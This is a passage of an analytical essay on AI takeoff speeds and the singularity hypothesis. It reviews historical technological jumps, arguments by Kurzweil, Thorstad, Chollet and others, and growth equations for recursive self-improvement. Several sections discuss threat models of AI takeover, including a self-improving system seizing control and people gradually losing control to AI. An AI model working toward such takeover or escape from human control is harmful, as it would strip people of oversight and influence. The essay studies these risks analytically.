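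They examined 38 trends and found 88 substantial jumps, spread over 20 of the trends. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14:

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
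| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
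| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

About a third of the trends contained a large, robust jump. The researchers treated this share as a loose upper bound for technology in general, because they had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

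The pattern of past jumps gives gradualists some support. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported that jumps were much more common in particular features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to what people wanted from it. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 times higher than any earlier weapon on record, but it was inaccurate and its shells carried a small charge. Even nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother in whatever people are trying hardest to improve.

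The study found no substantial jump in either of its two measures of AI. AlexNet, the 2012 system that many people credit with starting the modern AI boom, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition. Chess programs had improved so steadily that one result four years ahead of the trend stood out. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts was unconvinced by the arguments for expecting a large jump but called the question open.

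People who expect a hard takeoff read the same cases differently. Some jumps happened because steady progress crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a fast ocean liner, but could not cross an ocean. Planes improved for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. When one had the range, it went about four times as fast as the best liner. AI research could follow that pattern if companies need a person to check every stage of the work until systems are reliable enough to work unchecked. Years of improvement would then take effect at once. Such jumps can be predictable, though. Grace noted that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the jump in missile speed.

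Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace thought this needed checking, but if it holds, a sudden advance is a reason to expect more fast progress. In an average year, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump, but such jumps made up about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. The 14% figure is more relevant if AI is about to fit a century of progress into a few years, because the 0.1% figure was measured over ordinary years.

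One of the cases resembles a singularity. The size of British warships had been growing along a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, instead of about 400. Ships did not become infinitely large, and by many measures nobody built one bigger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. A hyperbolic trend can fit past data well and still end when growth reaches a limit that the data did not reflect.

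### Kurzweil's smooth curve

Kurzweil expects change to accelerate smoothly, with people changing along with their machines. His law of accelerating returns, which he set out in a 2001 essay, holds that an evolutionary process uses the products of each stage to create the next. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that run on older ones. Kurzweil argues that useful technology also attracts more money and effort, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises over time.

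Progress with any single method eventually slows as the method reaches its limits, producing an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil argues that people turn to a new method as the old one nears its limits. In computing he counted five successive methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The amount of calculation a dollar could buy kept growing through all of them. This is good evidence that a trend can outlast the technology behind it. But the trend is not guaranteed to continue, and it describes the price of computing, which is only one part of what intelligence requires.

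Marcus's *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* quotes a definition from an interview with Kurzweil, in which the singularity is the moment when people merge with AI through brain-to-computer interfaces and become much smarter. Kurzweil has long dated it to 2045. A merger would remove the contest between people and machines, but people would not keep up with AI if the interfaces improved more slowly. That could happen because developers can release a better model every few months, while devices inside the brain need surgery and years of medical trials.

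### Normal technology and a gentle singularity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much slower change than Kurzweil does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguished between inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital has to find out where the model fails, change how its staff work and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Electric motors were in factories for decades before they raised output much, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around them.

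Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that there is a point at which takeoff could start. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no capability threshold has special significance, that AGI would have no immediate effect on the world, and that even a long-term transformation of the economy is uncertain. They think the comparison with nuclear weapons, which Yudkowsky favours, leads to wrong predictions and bad policy.

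Their account is strongest for work in hospitals, courts and factories. It is weaker for AI companies, which are the first users of the systems they make. They can adopt a new AI research assistant the day it works, without a regulator's permission or a new building. Progress inside those companies could speed up a great deal before slow adoption elsewhere restrained it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the takeoff had already begun and that people living through it would find it manageable. He reasoned that an exponential curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and that people get used to each new wonder and soon expect more. He still expected dramatic results, predicting that systems would produce new insights in 2026, robots would do useful work in the physical world in 2027, and intelligence and energy would become abundant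 in the 2030s.

The same essay gives a reason to doubt that the transition would be gentle. Altman described present systems as an early form of recursive self-improvement and observed that progress would be very different if researchers could do ten years of work in a year, or in a month. Research at that speed would be an intelligence explosion. His argument that people adapt relies on changes they have had years to absorb, and the company he runs benefits if the public is calm about its plans. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, complains that executives who talk about the singularity don't define it. He adds that people could still shut AI systems off if they chose to.

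### One transformation after another

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, considered what might happen after AI reaches the human level. They use "AGI" for a system about as capable as a median person at most cognitive tasks. They set the bar for "ASI", or artificial superintelligence, very high. It would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so at least ten times faster. They discuss four pathways from one to the other, which could run in parallel:

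- Scaling, in which developers keep adding compute and data to the kind of system they already have.
- Paradigm shifts, in which they find new methods. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives new architectures and "world models", which predict how an environment will behave, as examples.
- Large collectives, in which superintelligence emerges from many AI systems working together.
- Recursive self-improvement.

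The report also estimates how fast the resources for all this are growing. Each year, better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplied together, these make "effective compute" grow about elevenfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold. They stress that each factor is uncertain.

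They expect a large change even if some of that growth stops. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task would fall by three-quarters each year even if spending did not increase. A task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "cognitive industrialization", in which the work that today's best systems can do becomes a cheap commodity. This would happen even if the most capable systems stopped improving, so it could transform many kinds of work without a takeoff.

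How quickly those systems would improve is harder to predict. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress. If ability grows in proportion to compute, the same growth produces exponential progress. Recursive improvement could make progress faster still, though according to the report, practical limits usually flatten such curves into an S-shape well before they reach infinity. These cases are hard to tell apart at the onset because acceleration and diminishing returns both grow exponentially, and a small difference between their rates determines the outcome.

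Genewein and colleagues conclude that it could be wrong to expect human-level AI to cause one great step. They think a series of transformative changes across science and technology might be a more accurate picture. This leaves open how fast the changes would come. Ten in ten years would still be very fast, and any one of them could be abrupt.

### Losing influence step by step

Early warnings about AI often described a single system that rapidly improved itself and seized control. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* discusses the claim that arguments for catastrophic risk have since moved away from that scenario. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their future even without an intelligence explosion or a coordinated seizure of power by machines.

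Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that large institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even where their formal rights are weak, because they can strike, leave or refuse to cooperate. If AI does the work more cheaply, an institution can serve people badly and still function. The researchers compare this with states funded by oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on their citizens' labour and taxes and are often less responsive to them.

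Each step could look sensible. A company might replace its managers with AI because its competitors have, and a ministry might use AI to draft rules because it is quicker. Losing influence in one area then makes losses in others harder to resist. For example, people with little economic power have less influence over the law, so they are less able to protect their remaining income. Kulveit and colleagues think any firm or country that held back alone would lose out to competitors, so people might see the problem clearly and still fail to stop it.

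A gradual process leaves time to respond. Citizens would keep their votes at first, and they could own shares in the companies that replace them and use AI to argue for their own interests. Some oil states with strong institutions have also remained democratic. The argument therefore shows that people could lose, depending on what they do, but not that they would. Still, it undermines the common reassurance that a slow takeoff would let people correct mistakes by trial and error. That method works well for faults that people can notice and reverse, but much less well when every individual step is profitable.

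### Does the difference matter?

In November 2026 the economist Noah Smith questioned whether the dispute over speed deserves so much attention. He noted that nobody counts AI's recent leap in mathematics as an intelligence explosion. If progress merely continues at this steady pace, he expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within relatively few years, with effects that would be hard to distinguish from those of an explosion.

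Smith also doubts that smooth progress in AI would bring smooth economic change. A technology usually does little for an industry until it becomes worth adopting, and then the industry's productivity rises quickly for a short time. He cites electrification and computer-controlled machines as examples. Steadily improving AI might therefore cause a long string of small, local singularities as it became good enough for one use after another.

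He also argues that if an explosion is possible at all, halving the pace of progress would only delay it, perhaps from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he does not believe governments could arrange one.

Smith's earlier writing is some evidence against the idea that steady progress has the same effects as an explosion. In *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, he wrote that machines more intelligent than people had certainly arrived, but most people were still living much the same lives. So far, the effects of very capable AI have lagged well behind its abilities.

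The best objection to Smith is that a hard takeoff would remove this interval. Two paths can lead to equally powerful machines but give people very different chances to influence the result. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that on the abrupt path, most people might still think powerful AI was thirty years away when it arrived, which would leave no time for trial and error. Even the two to five years that Smith dismisses would allow researchers to study several more generations of models. He replies that safety research could not keep up with an explosion in any case. That may be right, but it depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems before the explosion begins, and a slower approach gives them more time to learn.

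## The case that there will be no singularity

AI could keep improving quickly and still never reach a singularity, abrupt or gradual. Thorstad (2024) makes the most detailed argument for this view in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow.

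### The burden of proof

Thorstad takes the hypothesis to mean that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Even doubling every two years, which would be remarkable, takes twenty years to produce a thousandfold gain. Thorstad considers such growth so unusual that advocates of the hypothesis need strong evidence that it will happen, not just that it is possible.

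Rapid growth often does not last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model fitted population growth with a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect the total to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

The demand for strong evidence is fair, but it applies to an extreme version of the hypothesis. AI that outperformed every human expert and did a decade of research in a year would change the world without being a thousand times more intelligent than anyone. Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out, so an intelligence explosion does not require hyperbolic growth.

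### Harder ideas and bottlenecks

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Doubling the density of computer chips took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad expects automated researchers to have the same trouble, because the easy discoveries will already have been made.

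Walsh (2016) similarly argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that problems may get harder faster than the systems working on them improve. Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft, called this the "complexity brake".

But AI could also multiply the number of researchers. In the discussion below Harris's *Summary* (2024), a short account of Thorstad's paper, Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI noted that standard models of economic growth assume strong diminishing returns but still predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most useful work and the output can pay for more AI workers. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. They were one of his five reasons for doubt, and he was asking for an argument strong enough to outweigh those reasons. He added that his paper was about technology, not the economy. This second reply is less convincing, because a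 similar feedback loop could operate within AI research, where better systems supply more research labour.

Thorstad also doubts that there will be a singularity because one slow step could delay everything. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process runs only ten times faster. He thinks it implausible that mines, chip factories and power stations would all become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

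This is a good argument against a takeoff that lasts hours. It is weaker against one that lasts months, because research that ran ten times faster would already be an intelligence explosion by most definitions. The objection would be much more serious if half the work could not be sped up, because progress could then only double. Its strength therefore depends largely on how much of the work would stay slow. The main candidates for slow work are experiments limited by computing power, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines, and physical tests, which take just as long however intelligent the experimenter is, as Luuk (2026) observes in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*.

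### The limits of physics

Thorstad's examples of physical limits come from chip-making. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly makes them harder to cool, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. These limits apply to one technology, and engineers may find another.

The ultimate limits are much further away. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, more than 10³⁴ times what a current AI chip can do. Lloyd's computer would be hotter than the centre of the Sun, so no engineer will build anything close to it, but the calculation shows that the laws of physics alone leave a lot of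 room for progress. The human brain is better evidence of what is practical, because it shows that physics allows human-level intelligence on about 20 watts.

Any intelligence explosion would therefore reach a limit, but that limit might be far above the human level. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky warned against taking reassurance from a limit. He used the example of a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still too hot for a fireproof suit to protect anyone standing next to it.

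### Does more computing bring more intelligence?

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers' intelligence grew by as much.

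However, whether an improvement looks linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go players are ranked by Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating improves linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade. Weather forecasting is a special case because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially, so each extra day of accurate forecasting takes several times as much effort, no matter how clever the forecaster is.

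The survey does show that adding computing power alone brings smaller and smaller gains on many familiar measures. This weakens the case that faster chips by themselves would produce an intelligence explosion. It is weaker evidence against an explosion driven by better algorithms, and there is no agreed unit for measuring the resulting intelligence.

### Thorstad's replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

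Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that a relatively small gap in their design abilities made the difference between inventing a computer and inventing nothing of importance.

Thorstad objects that this example comes from the start of computing, when there were many easy discoveries to make, so it cannot show that returns will hold up over many later rounds. He also thinks it confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing such systems. Both objections succeed. Chalmers doesn't need the pattern to last forever, but one example from the first round is little evidence about much later ones.

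Thorstad examines Bostrom's other reasons one by one. Some are plausible forecasts of ordinary progress. For instance, a system that reads the whole Library of Congress would probably improve, but humanity already has that library and has made only limited progress with it. Others, such as the possibility that one clever insight will suffice, mostly restate the hope that an explosion will happen. The library comparison is a little unfair to Bostrom, because no single person has read it all, but the criticism is otherwise sound.

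Finally, Thorstad disputes Bostrom's historical argument that recalcitrance can fall, meaning that each further gain takes less effort. Bostrom supposed that capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that chip research needed an eighteenfold increase in effort, and he concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

Thorstad is right that the effort rose, but his conclusion does not follow. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. With eighteen times the effort, researchers were adding millions of times as many transistors a year, so the effort per added transistor fell enormously. By Bostrom's definition, hardware's recalcitrance therefore fell, though somewhat less than Bostrom had assumed. If design effort had grown in proportion to capacity, as Bostrom expects once machines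 do the designing, growth would still have been faster than exponential. Thorstad's reply therefore depends on his other claim, that intelligence rises far more slowly than hardware, and the evidence for that claim depends on the choice of scale.

Chalmers and Bostrom both wrote before AI systems did a noticeable share of AI research, so there may now be better evidence on either side. Philosophers have continued the argument. *Rebooting the Singularity* defends the hypothesis against recent criticism, while the abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* describes the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable but rapid self-improvement as credible.

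### Is intelligence one quantity?

Some critics reject the question of how fast intelligence could grow because they don't think intelligence is a single quantity. The AI researcher François Chollet argued this in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). In his view, a human mind is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is in being an octopus. He also argued that much of what we call human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people, and noted that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world.

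Chollet appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought it useless for setting limits on AI. MIRI's reply uses coin tosses to explain why. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance does well with one particular coin. A program that learns from past tosses does nearly as well with that coin and much better with others. A person can also notice when the tosses repeat a pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. Each method is more general than the one before. None would work in a universe without patterns, but ours is full of them, so one mind can be usefully more general than another.

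Yudkowsky also denied that the range of human ability tells us much about the possible range, noting that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's. On learning from culture, he cited the program AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the example doesn't show that a machine could work out all of science as quickly. Yudkowsky broadly accepted Chollet's observation that recent science had progressed only linearly despite rapidly growing resources. He blamed human bureaucracies, but gave little evidence that machines would escape the problem.

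Riemer and Peter (2026), two University of Sydney professors, wrote *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* in response to a claim Altman made on a podcast that July. They objected that "there is no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They argued that human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs, while a language model has no body and needs nothing. A model can draft a contract better than nearly anyone and still fail at something a child can do, so in their view it makes no sense to ask whether humans or models are more intelligent.

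Machines' abilities are uneven, but this does not show that they lack general ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks. By the same reasoning, a brilliant result on an IQ test doesn't establish broad ability. Intelligence can also be a useful concept even if it is imprecise. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares it to physical strength. It may be impossible to say which of two champions in different sports is stronger, but either is clearly stronger than a toddler.

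As Chalmers pointed out, an intelligence explosion doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, only growth in an ability such as AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the process in terms of the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform and how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Both could rise rapidly while the systems remained very bad at cooking or comforting a friend.

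This answer preserves the case for an intelligence explosion but weakens the case for a singularity. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) quotes Walsh's complaint that people confuse being able to do a task with being able to improve at it. The two abilities are similar when the task is AI research, but they can be very different in medicine or diplomacy. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) accordingly argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence. Believers in a singularity must therefore also assume that the methods that make machines better AI researchers make them better at most other things.

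Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the vision of a single machine bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence almost certainly wrong. As their title suggests, they still expect an intelligence explosion of some kind.

### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. He thinks text leaves out most of what a child or even a cat knows about how objects behave. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed machines that would learn how the world works largely by observing it and plan by predicting the effects of their actions.

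If LeCun is right, the companies that are enlarging language models may be using the wrong method, and forecasts that extrapolate from the models' progress give dates that are too early. But he objects to the method and still expects machines to surpass people eventually. Language models might also help to find a better method even if they never reach human-level intelligence. Their successes in mathematics show that training on text can greatly improve abstract reasoning, but are little evidence of whether the models understand physical settings such as a kitchen.

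### "Not yet" and "never"

Other sceptics rely on the record so far. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, compared the forecasts in *AI 2027* and in a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares with the evidence from 2023 to 2025. He found no case of sustained, autonomous self-improvement. He wrote that experiments designed to produce it brought modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and that people had devised every major new architecture.

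El Louadi's two charts are much weaker evidence than they look. One shows AI improving smoothly from 2012 to 2025, with no sudden acceleration. He calculated that improvement from the growth in training compute, using a 2020 formula for how far a model's errors should fall, rather than plotting measured results. The formula leaves out better algorithms, so the chart could not have shown an acceleration caused by AI inventing them.

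The other chart shows annual research spending rising from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. The yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi read this as diminishing returns, but the gains had to shrink because the best systems were already close to full marks by 2025.

Later evidence has made El Louadi's claim that recursive self-improvement has no current impact out of date. OpenAI's agents now complete many research tasks alone, and METR's best guess is that Anthropic's own AI accounts for most of a recent doubling in the company's pace. Tadepalli writes that some version of the loop already operates. But no one has yet observed a loop that could sustain itself, so that progress kept accelerating without more compute or human researchers. OpenAI's figures also don't show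 a model inventing a new architecture, so that part of El Louadi's account may still hold.

El Louadi acknowledges that data up to 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration, but he thinks sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make us more sceptical. They should make us only slightly more sceptical, because for nearly all of that time no machine could do useful AI research, and the process Good described could not have started without one that could.

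Riemer and Peter give another reason to say "not yet". A language model's parameters are fixed once training ends, so the model learns nothing from its work, and people start every training run that produces a better one. This limitation matters, and Bostrom agrees, though he sees the "first stirrings" of self-improvement. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares using current AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". But Good's argument was about machines that design their successors, and a machine with fixed parameters can do that. Marcus doubts that there will be a single magic moment, and forecasts that if there is one, it will not come this decade.

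Showing that a singularity is impossible would require a stronger argument, such as proof that research ability has a ceiling near the human level or that research gets harder faster than any growth in effort can offset. Nobody has established either, and Thorstad says his reasons for doubting the singularity hypothesis do not make it physically impossible.

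## Whether AI research by AI can keep accelerating itself

Research may get harder as AI improves, but better AI may also supply more researchers. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger. Several researchers have studied this question by applying equations that economists developed to explain the growth of whole economies.

### One exponent, three kinds of growth

Let A be the ability of AI systems on some numerical scale, and let dA/dt be the speed at which it rises. The simplest model of AI improving AI is

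dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes how strongly a gain in ability speeds up further gains. When A doubles, the speed of improvement changes by a factor of 2^r.

The increase from 2 to 4 is twice the increase from 1 to 2, so each doubling takes the same time only if the rate of improvement also doubles. This happens when r is exactly 1, and growth is then exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Ability can still rise forever, but its percentage growth slows. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the doubling times shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total. A then goes to infinity at a definite date, which is called "singular growth".

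In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the factor is 0.707, so the next doublings take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and so on. The infinite series adds up to 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. The first ten doublings, which make ability about a thousand times greater, take almost 40 of those months, and all the later doublings fit into the last six weeks.

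The table shows how the result changes with r when the first doubling always takes 12 months.

| r | Second doubling | Ten doublings | A reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 75 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 12.9 months | 13.9 years | Never |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 11.2 months | 7.5 years | After 14.9 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 3.3 years | After 3.4 years |

Values of r close to 1 are hard to tell apart at first. The second doubling differs by less than two months between r = 0.9 and r = 1.1, although only the curve for 1.1 ever reaches infinity. For most practical purposes, whether a thousandfold gain takes three years or seventy-five also matters more than whether the curve reaches infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. People who use these models think the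 models could fit progress until it reaches some limit.

Even if smarter machines always improve themselves faster than duller ones, there may be no intelligence explosion. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, gives an example in which the speed of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence, so intelligence rises barely faster than linearly. According to the post, this is a reason to doubt Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and it is very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in computer chess.

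### Where the exponent comes from

The value of r does not have to be a guess. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research that splits it into parts that people can try to measure:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers repeating each other's work and needing to coordinate. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much.

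The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a team of fixed size improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's percentage gain falls by about 30% each time technology doubles. With a fixed number of researchers and a positive β, growth therefore slows. Jones attributed steady growth in the past to a rising number of researchers.

AI changes this because technology can now produce researchers. Suppose that AI systems already do research as well as people, and let A measure how efficiently they use computing power. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The research workforce is then L = CA, where C is the amount of compute. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

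dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays constant, this reduces to the simple growth equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the gain from extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the research.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which then does 62% more research, but each percentage gain has become 41% harder. The next doubling therefore takes about 13% less time, and r is 1.2. If β were 0.9 instead, the next doubling would take 15% longer.

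Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use r for a different quantity, the ratio λ/β, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In the first example it is 1.4, not 1.2. Both versions of r cross 1 when λ equals β, but values from different papers can be compared directly only if the papers use the same definition. Davidson's 2023 model had a similar threshold. *the ai explosion might never happen*, a post on LessWrong, summarises the model as showing that strong enough returns to software research lead to "quicker and quicker doublings". Davidson forecast that going from 20% to full automation would take about three years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

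In this version of Jones's model, AI gets cheaper to run but no more intelligent. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as a rough lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. But extra copies may help less than they do in the model. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam looked at experiments in which many AI agents work in parallel. More agents solved many problems faster, but on harder problems the benefit of adding agents often shrank very quickly and sometimes seemed to stop.

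In Jones's terms, that would mean a low λ. A million times as many researchers would do almost 16,000 times as much research if λ were 0.7, but only about 16 times as much if it were 0.2. Naam, a futurist and novelist, acknowledges that there is little data and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the result. Many agents working on one hard problem are also an imperfect guide to a research field, where thousands of largely separate experiments can run at once.

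### What past research suggests

The best-known evidence on β is that doubling the density of computer chips came to require eighteen times as much effort, which shows that ideas got harder to find. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026) credits the estimate to Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors.

Research effort on chips rose eighteenfold, or about 4 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Chip research therefore produced roughly five doublings for each doubling of effort, far above the one needed for a feedback loop to keep accelerating. The rise in effort thus doesn't show that improvements became harder to find too fast for such a loop. However, transistors per chip are a poor measure of intelligence, and the figure leaves out the rising cost of factories. Chips are also an unusually successful technology, and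 the same calculation for drug research would give a much lower figure.

The evidence on software is more relevant but less certain. Ege Erdil and two colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson both made estimates from past progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, on both sets of estimates, existing software ideas do not help enough in producing new ones for progress to accelerate by itself. That result leaves out the extra labour that better AI supplies. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, which also published Eth and Davidson's report, concludes that software progress is more likely than not to accelerate once AI does all the research.

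The figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected also allow a rough calculation for AI itself. If progress has been steady, λ/β is approximately the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Estimates of how fast the best developers' algorithms improve range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. Research effort, counting both staff and computing power, has roughly tripled each year. Plausible values of the ratio therefore range from about 0.8 to 2.1, on both sides of the threshold.

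The range is wide because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers estimate how much of a model's improvement came from extra compute and attribute the rest to better algorithms, but companies have published little about the compute they have used since 2024. Staff counts are also a poor guide to the number of researchers. Some algorithmic improvements seem to work much better at large scale, so part of the measured progress might disappear if compute stopped growing.

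### The time a generation takes

In the growth equations, every improvement immediately helps with the next one. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can do any research. In August 2026, Ord worked out how this delay would affect an intelligence explosion.

Ord gives the example of a microphone that howls because it is too near its speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, and the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to matter much, but in AI research each step could last months or years.

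Ord calls the length of a step the generation time. If it never changes, only a finite number of generations can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount to A, so A cannot be infinite on that date, however large the improvements are. If improvement is continuous and its speed is proportional to the square of A, A becomes infinite in a finite time. If the same rule applies once per generation, growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially, but A stays finite.

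Ord's theorem gives two conditions for singular growth, and a process must meet both. Generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, and the total gain from those generations must grow without limit.

Infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit. If they take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the total is only about 1.64 years. In that case, even adding the same small amount to A in each generation would produce a singularity.

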